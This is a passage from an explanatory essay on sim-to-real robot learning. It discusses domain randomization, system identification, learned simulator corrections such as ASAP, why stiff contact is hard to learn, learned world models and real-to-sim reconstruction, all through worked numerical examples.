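An engineer who sets a fixed range has to guess how much variation the policy can learn to handle. For a later robot hand that manipulated a Rubik's Cube, OpenAI used automatic domain randomization, which Iannotta and colleagues describe as drawing parameters from a distribution that changes during training. An experiment in *EigenDEXplore* (2026) uses the same method to train a simulated hand to turn a large cube. Each time the policy reaches a set level of success, the program widens the ranges for sensor noise, delays and physical properties.

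This relieves the engineer only of deciding how wide each range finally becomes. Somebody still has to list the properties that may vary, choose where the ranges start, and decide how much success is enough. A property that isn't on the list stays fixed no matter how long training lasts.

The widening also stops when the policy starts to fail, regardless of real-world conditions. If success drops when the friction coefficient falls below 0.3, the range stops there, even if real objects are slipperier. An automatic range can be far wider than the robot's actual surroundings require, which wastes training, or it can stop just short of covering them.

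### A quadruped that transferred without randomization

Xie, Da and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamics Randomization Revisited*, found a case in which randomization was not necessary, although the results with the puck and the block make it look indispensable. They worked with the Laikago, a four-legged robot from Unitree. An earlier team had trained the same model of robot to perform similar gaits and found that, even with randomization, its policies needed further adaptation on the real robot.

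Xie and colleagues trained policies in Isaac Gym without randomizing the robot's dynamics, and the real Laikago walked, trotted and paced with them at the first attempt. They then tested how much error the policies could tolerate. When trotting, the real robot carried an extra 10 kilograms, close to the average of 9 in simulation, and tolerated an artificial delay of 16 milliseconds, compared with 17 in simulation. It did worse on slopes, climbing 4 degrees in both gaits, while the simulated robot climbed 11 when trotting and 13 when pacing. To protect the hardware, the team tested only one policy per gait on the real robot.

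The policies trained without deliberate randomization could already handle larger errors than most engineers randomize over. The manufacturer's figure for body mass is usually within 5 percent of the truth, and the real delay was under 4 milliseconds. Training still included some variation, because the learning algorithm adds random changes to the policy's commands to explore. The team also did other engineering work, smoothing the commands on the real robot and correcting drift in its velocity estimates by hand.

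#### Two failures that randomization didn't fix

To find out why the earlier team had needed more, Xie and colleagues copied two of its design choices separately. First they removed the body's velocity from the inputs to the pacing policy. A pacing robot lifts both legs on one side together, so it sways, and the policy needs its sideways velocity. Without it, the real robot often fell. Randomizing mass, inertia, motor gain and delay didn't prevent this, and neither did sideways pushes during training.

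The other choice was the position gain of the motors. Xie and colleagues normally used 40 newton-metres per radian, and the earlier team had used 220. With a trotting policy that used a gain of 160, the real robot moved stiffly and sometimes kicked its feet backward before they reached the ground. The policy failed with and without randomization.

The formula for motor torque helps explain the difference. If a foot lands early and stops a joint 0.1 radians from where the policy expected it, the torque is off by 4 newton-metres at a gain of 40 and by 16 newton-metres at a gain of 160. With the low gain, the joints stay far from their targets, and the policy learns to use the targets to set forces, as Hwangbo and colleagues had observed with ANYmal. With the high gain, the policy mostly controls positions, so a mistimed contact produces a large, sudden force.

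#### What randomization cost

Randomization changed these policies mainly by making them tolerate longer delays. The table gives the largest disturbance each policy could withstand in simulation, averaged over three training runs.

| Policy | Extra mass | Delay | Sideways push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pacing without velocity input | 18 kg | 12 ms | 22 N |
| The same with randomization | 9 kg | 38 ms | 13 N |
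| Trotting with high gain | 18 kg | 17 ms | 18 N |
| The same with randomization | 8 kg | 41 ms | 12 N |

Some of these figures varied a lot between runs, especially the 18 kilograms for trotting. Still, tolerance of extra mass fell in both cases even though mass was one of the randomized properties. Training had prepared the policies for delays of up to 20 milliseconds on a robot whose real delay was under 4, and this made them perform worse in other respects.

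Randomization also slowed the design that worked. The ordinary trotting policy reached 1.1 metres per second without it and 0.9 with it, both in simulation and on the robot. As in the braking example, training for a wider range of conditions made the robot move more cautiously.

Xie and colleagues conclude that randomization is "neither necessary nor sufficient" in some settings. But when they randomized only the delay, the longest delay the robot could tolerate rose from 17 to 32 milliseconds, both in simulation and on the real robot. They recommend using simulation to find which errors a policy is sensitive to, then randomizing only those that are both important and likely.

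Their results are consistent with those from the puck and the block. The Laikago's mass and delay were close to their simulated values, and its gaits were ordinary. Dactyl's hand pulls its joints with tendons, while its simulated copy applied torque to the joints directly, and every turn of the block involved many small contacts. Randomization can help more when the mismatch between simulation and robot is larger. But the engineer has to judge how large the mismatch is, and on the Laikago that judgment changed the robot's speed by about a fifth.

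### The tennis robot's narrow ranges

A recent tennis-playing humanoid shows how selective such judgments can be. In *Learning Athletic Humanoid Tennis Skills from Imperfect Human Motion Data*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained a Unitree G1 in MuJoCo to return balls to a target. Their system, LATENT, takes strokes and footwork from fragments of human motion and learns in simulation how to combine and correct them. Their ranges for some of the physical properties were as follows.

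| Property | Range in training |
|---|---|
| Mass of the ball | 95% to 105% of the standard value |
| Bounciness of the ball on the ground | 0.71 to 0.79 |
| Air-drag coefficient of the ball | 0.01 to 0.04 |
| Mass of the racket | 80% to 120% of the standard value |
| Friction coefficient of the feet | 1.0 to 2.5 |

With these bounciness values, a ball that falls from 1 metre rebounds to between 50 and 62 centimetres. The range for drag is much wider. At 15 metres per second, drag slows the ball by between 2.3 and 9 metres per second squared, and the upper figure is nearly as strong as gravity. The team probably chose wider ranges for the properties it was less sure of. But the friction range includes no slippery ground, so the robot never practised on anything like a wet court.

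In real rallies with people, the robot returned 91 percent of forehands and 78 percent of backhands into the court. When the team trained it without randomizing the ball's physics, the figures fell to 17 and 25 percent. Trained without noise and delay in its observations of the ball, it returned half of the forehands and no backhands. The samples are small (the percentages fit 17 good returns out of 20 for the full system and 3 out of 14 without randomized ball physics), but a difference that large is unlikely to be chance.

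Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that adequate randomization can replace precise measurement of the ball. The experiment supports a slightly weaker claim, because they compared randomizing the ball's properties with fixing them, but not with fixing them at carefully measured values. Fixing the drag at the right value might have worked nearly as well.

The system has since played in a public demonstration at the World Humanoid Robot Games in August 2026, where it kept up three rallies of more than 20 exchanges each, according to 虎嗅网's *从打球机器人，看Physical AI 的路线之争* (2026). The article argues that such systems still use physical models, which used to supply a single answer and now set the range of reasonable conditions. Engineers still have to judge which quantities are worth varying.

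### Effects that no range contains

A range can only vary something that the engine's equations include. The drag force on the simulated tennis ball is

F = −k · m · |v| · v

where m is the ball's mass, v is its velocity and k is the drag coefficient. Whatever value k takes, the force points straight back along the ball's path. A spinning ball also feels a force at right angles to its path, called the Magnus force, which makes it dip, float or curve. No choice of k can bend a path sideways. If spin accelerated a ball sideways by 2 metres per second squared for 0.8 seconds, the ball would arrive 64 centimetres from where drag alone would have taken it.

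The robot may still play well despite this omission, because its policy receives a new estimate of the ball's position and velocity 50 times per second. It can follow a curving ball and correct its stroke until shortly before impact. This feedback can partly make up for what a range leaves out. The rallies show that the simplification was good enough for the balls those players hit, but an opponent who hits with heavy spin would be a harder test.

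Dactyl's simulation had omissions of this kind. The simulated hand lacked the real hand's screw holes, and an edge of the block sometimes caught in one. The team also tried a sphere, but the hand never managed more than a few rotations in a row. They suggest that they hadn't randomized the parameters that govern rolling, or that a rolling object is more sensitive to flaws such as screw holes. More variation could fix the first problem, but to fix the second, somebody has to notice the holes and add them to the model.

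Random forces are the usual remedy for unmodelled effects, and they help. Dactyl's hand needed them, along with other stand-ins for such effects. A policy can also be robust to a change that nobody simulated. When Peng and colleagues stuck a packet of chips to the bottom of their puck, which lowered its friction and changed its contact with the table, the arm still succeeded in 91 percent of attempts.

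But robustness to pushes doesn't carry over to everything else. It didn't make up for the Laikago's missing velocity input or the quadruped Minitaur's bad motor model. In *What Matters in Humanoid General Motion Tracking?*, researchers pushed and dragged their G1 by hand while it was moving, and it kept or recovered its balance. They didn't expect that robustness to extend to walking on a mattress.

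This is probably because random pushes don't depend on what the robot does, while most omitted effects do. A mattress sinks further under a harder step, and a cardboard box dents more under a firmer grip. A policy trained with random pushes can learn to recover when a box slips, but nothing in its training would lead it to grip the box more gently, because the simulated boxes never dent.

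## Whether measured data can replace the engineer's assumptions

A third position in the debate treats an engineer's assumptions as placeholders for measurements that nobody has made yet. No range of friction coefficients will make a rigid box dent, for example, but people can record how a real box dents. On this view, a simulator fitted to recordings of the real world, or learned from them, should reflect the world instead of the engineer's assumptions. Levine also wants real data, but mainly to train the policy itself, whereas this approach uses the data to improve the simulator and still trains the policy there.

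World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) makes the ambitious claim that simulations reconstructed from real tasks can be a primary source of a robot's training, not just a supplement to data from hardware.

### Fitting the engine's parameters

System identification keeps the engine's equations and estimates the numbers in them, as Bjelonic and colleagues did for motors. A program replays commands recorded on the real robot and computes an error such as

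E(θ) = Σ ( x_sim(t, θ) − x_real(t) )²

where θ is the list of parameters, x is a position, and the sum runs over the recorded moments t. The program adjusts θ until the error stops falling.

Flores Alvarez and colleagues also fitted the simulated motors of their 270-gram quadruped to recordings of a leg in the air. They had trouble telling stiffness from armature when a motor was at its limit. They therefore kept stiffness close to the value in the motor's firmware, much as Bjelonic and colleagues took the gains as known.

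A good fit can also be misleading. Suppose a 1-kilogram block slides over an oily surface. Dry friction has a coefficient of 0.2, and the oil adds a drag of 0.981 newtons for every metre per second of speed. At speed v the block slows down at a rate of

a = 0.2 × 9.81 + 0.981 × v

The engine models only dry friction, so its simulated block decelerates at 9.81 × μ metres per second squared at any speed. The engineer measures a deceleration of 2.94 metres per second squared at 1 metre per second and fits μ = 0.3. The simulation now matches the measurement, and further measurements at that speed would match too. At 2 metres per second, the engine still predicts 2.94, but the real block decelerates at 3.92.

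The fitted value also depends on what the engineer measures. A block that starts at 1 metre per second slides 19.3 centimetres before it stops. If the engineer fits the engine to that distance instead of the initial deceleration, the friction coefficient comes out at 0.26, but neither fit gives the block's real coefficient of dry friction.

Measurements at both speeds expose the problem, because no single coefficient matches both decelerations. If the engineer then adds a drag term with an unknown strength c, the two measurements give

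9.81μ + c = 2.943

9.81μ + 2c = 3.924

Subtracting one equation from the other gives c = 0.981, and μ is then 0.2. These are the true values, but to get them from the data, somebody had to think to try a second speed and add drag to the equations. The tossed acrylic cube may be a real example of the same problem, since no engine predicted its motion best with the measured friction coefficient.

### Learning a correction to the engine

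In *ASAP*, Gao, Xiao and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to compensate for an engine's errors instead of looking for better parameters. ANYmal's actuator network and Swift's fitted corrections had already combined learned parts with conventional mechanics. Gao and colleagues applied the idea to the Unitree G1 humanoid in four steps.

1. They trained policies in Isaac Gym to imitate human movements, ran them on the robot, and recorded the commands and the resulting motion with motion-capture cameras and the robot's own sensors.
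2. They placed the simulated robot in a recorded state and gave it the recorded command plus a correction from the network. The network earned more reward the closer the next simulated state came to the recorded one, and less if its correction was large.
3. They froze the network, left it inside the simulation and continued training the policies there.
4. They removed the network and ran the new policies on the real robot.

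During the third step, the simulation computes the next state as

s_next = f( s, a + Δ(s, a) )

where f is the original engine, s is the robot's state, a is the policy's command and Δ is the learned correction. Suppose a command produces 10 newton-metres of torque in simulation but only 8 on the real robot. The network learns to weaken the command until the simulated joint also produces 8, and the policy learns to ask for more. The real motor is already weak, so it needs no correction.

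The team first tested the method between engines, training in Isaac Gym and using a second engine as a stand-in for reality, which let them collect as much data as they wanted. The table gives results with Isaac Sim as the stand-in. Position errors are in millimetres, averaged over the robot's body. The replay column shows how far one-second replays in Isaac Gym departed from the recorded motion with each kind of correction. The other columns give results for policies trained with that correction and tested in Isaac Sim on the hardest motions.

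| Correction to Isaac Gym | Replay error | Policy's position error | Policy's error relative to the pelvis | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.8 | 148 | 51.6 | 100% |
| System identification | 77.6 | 165 | 58.4 | 100% |
| Learned, added to the motion | 68.1 | 137 | 60.2 | 67% |
| Learned, added to the commands | 37.9 | 129 | 56.5 | 100% |

The team's own method, which corrects the commands, halved the replay error and gave the lowest position error. System identification slightly improved the replay but made the policy worse. It could adjust only the pelvis's mass and centre of mass and the gains of the 23 joints. If these already matched in both engines, it was changing correct values to compensate for a difference elsewhere, much as the engineer with the oily block did.

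But when the error is measured relative to the pelvis, which ignores any drift of the whole body across the floor, the policy with no correction was the best of the four on the hardest motions. Gao and colleagues present their method as consistently better, which is fair for position but not for posture in this test.

Random noise could explain some of the gain more simply, since it also makes policies more robust. To check this, the team trained policies with random changes to the commands and tested them in Genesis. Moderate noise helped, but less than the learned correction did. The network's corrections were largest at the ankles and knees, a pattern that noise spread evenly over the joints can't reproduce.

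#### What it took on the real robot

The team could collect much less data on the real G1. Even in simulation, correcting all 23 joints took more than 400 recorded motions. On the real robot, jumps and kicks quickly overheated the motors, and two robots broke during data collection. The team therefore recorded 100 motions and corrected only the four ankle joints, whose mechanical linkages are hard to model.

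The position error in a kick fell from 61.2 to 50.2 millimetres. It fell from 159 to 112 millimetres in a basketball celebration that involves balancing on one leg, which was not among the motions used to train the correction. The error relative to the pelvis also fell in both cases. The celebration result matters more for the third position, because it suggests that the network learned something about the ankles and not just about the recorded movements. However, the comparison covers two motions, and the team didn't test system identification or random noise on the real robot. The experiment shows that measured data improved the simulation, but not that a learned correction was the best use of the data.

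Where a correction enters the simulation also limits what it can represent. Gao and colleagues' network acts only through the joints, so it can't reproduce a gust of wind that carries a jumping robot sideways, or lower the simulated floor's friction coefficient if the real floor is more slippery. A correction added directly to the motion has no such limit, but Gao and colleagues found that it overfitted and that its errors grew over time, perhaps because of that freedom. Restricting the network to the joints was an assumption about where the engine's errors lay, and it seems to have been useful.

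### Why stiff contact is hard to learn

A more radical approach would drop the engine's equations and let a network learn all the mechanics from recordings. Parmar, Halm and Posa (2021), in *Fundamental Challenges in Deep Learning for Stiff Contact Dynamics*, investigated why contact makes this difficult.

When a hard object hits a hard floor, its velocity changes almost instantly. Suppose a foot falls at 1 metre per second and a camera misjudges its height by 1 millimetre, which shifts the apparent moment of impact by 1 millisecond. If a soft floor stops the foot at a steady rate over 50 milliseconds, the timing error changes the foot's apparent speed by only 0.02 metres per second. If a hard floor stops it at once, the apparent speed is wrong by the full 1 metre per second for that millisecond.

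Neural networks tend to fit the smoothest curve through their data, which works for a gentle slowdown but blurs a sudden stop. Small differences can also change the outcome. For example, a die that lands on a corner can tip either way, depending on which side of the corner its centre of mass is on.

To isolate the effect of stiffness, Parmar and colleagues generated their data in MuJoCo, where they could change stiffness alone. They simulated throws of a cube with the same size and mass as the tossed acrylic one and added small measurement errors. On an average throw, the cube sank up to 40 millimetres into the floor at the softest setting and 12 millimetres at the hardest, which is close to MuJoCo's default. Real objects like it often deform too little to see, so even the hardest setting was much softer than reality.

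The networks predicted a third of a second of motion, long enough for an impact and some tumbling. Networks trained on 5,000 throws at the hardest setting still did worse than networks trained on 50 throws at the softest. Noise alone can't account for this, because MuJoCo itself, run with the correct equations from the noisy starting conditions, made errors at least ten times smaller than the networks'.

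More data also helped less when contact was hard. Increasing the number of throws from 50 to 5,000 reduced the extra error on unfamiliar data by a factor of more than 100 for the two softer settings, but by a factor of less than 10 for the hardest.

This seriously weakens the hope that enough recordings will make assumptions unnecessary, although it concerns general-purpose networks that had to learn contact from data. Parmar and colleagues point to ContactNets, a compromise from their own laboratory, which learns an object's shape and friction but places them inside a physics-based simulator. The simulator produces the sudden stops, so the network doesn't have to. However, the method assumes dry friction and impacts without bounce, and needs considerable knowledge of the system. ASAP, four years later, also kept the engine's contact equations and learned only a correction to add.

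Some teams avoid choosing a friction coefficient by not computing contact at all. *Real2Render2Real* (2025) starts from a smartphone scan of an object and a video of a person handling it. The program sets the positions of the robot and the object directly in every frame and uses Isaac Lab only to render realistic images, from which a policy learns to imitate the movement. Because the object follows a prescribed path, it can't slip, so the policy gets no practice with a failing grip.

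### Learned world models

A learned world model replaces the physics engine with a network that predicts what a robot's cameras will see, given recent images and the robot's next commands. A policy uses the predicted images to choose its next command, and the loop repeats as it would in an ordinary simulator. The network has to learn the effects of mass and friction from recordings, so no one writes down a mass or a friction law.

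Each generated image becomes part of the input for the next, so small mistakes can build up. A finger that is slightly out of place in one frame may pass through a cup a second later. Cameras also don't record forces. A gentle grip and a firm one can look identical until the object slips, so the network can learn the difference only from recordings that include slips.

NVIDIA released four models for interactive simulation in its Cosmos 3 family on 5 November 2026 (Joshi, 2026, *New NVIDIA Cosmos 3 Open Models for Interactive World Simulation*). According to *Cosmos 3 splits physics simulation from rendering*, a blog post by the developer O'Shei (2026), two of them divide the work between physics engine and network in opposite ways.

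Sim-Transfer uses measured data to replace the engineer's assumptions about appearance, but not those about force. A conventional physics engine still computes contact. It also supplies the distance to each surface and the outlines of objects, and the network turns these into realistic camera images. A policy trained on the images would still learn the engine's friction law and contact softness.

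Sim-Bimanual predicts images directly from a two-armed robot's commands, expressed as 59 joint values. NVIDIA's documentation for the model family, *Cosmos 3*, describes this kind of input as a list of control or state values for each frame, such as joint positions and the state of a gripper. To keep long predictions stable, NVIDIA trained the new models partly on their own generated images, which exposed them to their own errors during training.

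O'Shei considers it far more reliable to let an engine compute the physics first, and says the real test is whether policies trained on the generated images transfer to hardware. The first claim is one developer's judgment, not a measurement, but general-purpose networks had trouble with stiff contact, which is a reason to take it seriously.

World models may be useful sooner for comparing policies than for training them. Runway's *accelerating robot policy evaluation* reports that its model, trained on large-scale video and then adjusted with data on a robot's joint states, ranked eight policies in the same order as tests on the real robot. The result draws on more than 16,000 human evaluations, so people's judgments are part of the measurement. A random ranking of eight policies would match the real one about once in 40,320 tries, but policies are much easier to rank correctly when their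 performance differs widely.

### Simulations built from real tasks

World Labs combines several of these methods. In July 2026, it took over the robotics company SceniX, which had developed what the two companies call a real-to-sim-to-real engine. The team records a real task, including the robot, cameras, objects and demonstrations, and reconstructs it as an interactive simulation. To check the reconstruction, they run the same sequence of commands on the real robot and in the simulation, without letting the robot react to what it sees, and compare how the objects move.

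As with Cassie's replayed landings, feedback can't hide the simulation's errors, which makes this a more demanding test than successful transfer.

The team then varies the scene, including its physics, and trains policies in thousands of versions. According to World Labs, policies with no real-world training data ran on physical robots for an hour without human help in each of five tasks. One robot routed a power cord around a refrigerator, and another plugged and unplugged cables. These tasks involve flexible cables, while most engines are built around rigid objects. Five hours without a failure don't rule out regular failures, because robots that failed once every five hours on average would still have about a 37 percent chance of getting that result.

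World Labs also used its simulation to predict how well policies would pass a cube from one robot hand to the other. It tested each version of a policy 2,000 times in simulation and 100 times in reality, with half of the trials at cube positions outside the range used in training. Policies that did better in simulation also did better on the robot, and the simulated and real failures occurred in similar places. Fifty real trials per condition are enough to confirm large differences between policies but not small ones, because a policy with a true success rate of 50 percent will usually score anywhere between 36 and 64 percent.

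These results come from a company describing its own product, and it does not say how many runs it attempted. It does acknowledge that "real environments do not come with clean measurements" and that an object's weight, shape and friction may all be uncertain. Its system therefore uses different modelling techniques depending on "what matters for each task".

### What people still decide

Measured data can determine the value of a friction coefficient, but only after an engineer has decided that the model should have one. Engineers also have to judge what matters for each task, which parameters system identification should estimate, and where a learned correction should enter the model. These judgments are assumptions of the kind that measurement was supposed to replace.

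Automation replaces human judgment in some of these decisions. Docca reports that MicroAGI, a company training a robot arm to swap Ethernet cables, has automated both the creation and the calibration of its simulations. But the simulations run in Newton, so the calibration still adjusts a model in which Newton's developers have fixed the possible forms of contact.

The choice of recordings also affects what a network learns. Gao and colleagues found that their network, which had learned the difference between two simulators, corrected the left and right sides of the G1 differently. There is no obvious reason for either simulator to treat a left leg differently from a right one. The asymmetry probably came from the movements in the data, since recordings of a person kicking with the right foot teach the network little about kicking with the left. World models have the same problem on a larger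 scale. If part of their training video comes from a physics engine, their data also contains that engine's assumptions.

People also decide what counts as a small error. NVIDIA's *SimFoundry*, a system that generates simulated scenes, reports that in one case the policy DreamZero succeeded in 28 percent of simulated attempts and 16 percent of real ones. NVIDIA judges the simulator partly by how well simulated and real success rates correlate across policies. That correlation would be perfect even if every policy did exactly 12 points better in simulation. World Labs likewise argues that a useful simulation doesn't have to match real success rates, as long as it supports the same decisions. That is reasonable for a team choosing between two policies, but a hospital deciding whether either one is safe enough needs to know the real success rate.

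The most accurate prediction does not always produce the best robot. In Gao and colleagues' one-second replays, the correction added to the motion reproduced the robot's posture relative to the pelvis better than any other method, but policies trained with it failed a third of the hardest motions.

### Testing the choices against new data

Holders of the third position can answer that a choice is harmless if people can find out when it is wrong. A guess about friction that nobody checks stays in the simulator indefinitely, whereas new recordings can contradict a fitted model's predictions. The coefficient of 0.3 for the oily block fails as soon as someone slides the block at 2 metres per second. The corrected model, which includes drag, predicts a deceleration of 4.9 metres per second squared at 3 metres per second. If that prediction also fails, the engineer knows that the drag law needs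 revising.

This strong reply distinguishes measurement from simply replacing one person's assumptions with another's. The same tests should bring two engineers who start with different models closer to agreement, at least in the conditions they test. Gao and colleagues used a balancing motion as a check of this kind, and the ankle correction passed.

New data come from policies that already work well enough to run on a robot, but training explores movements that no one has recorded. Each new policy may therefore need new measurements, as Swift's did.

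The measurements that would improve a physics engine most are also the riskiest to collect. Cautious movements are safe to record but reveal little about contact. Falls, hard landings and skids would reveal much more, but they can break the robot.
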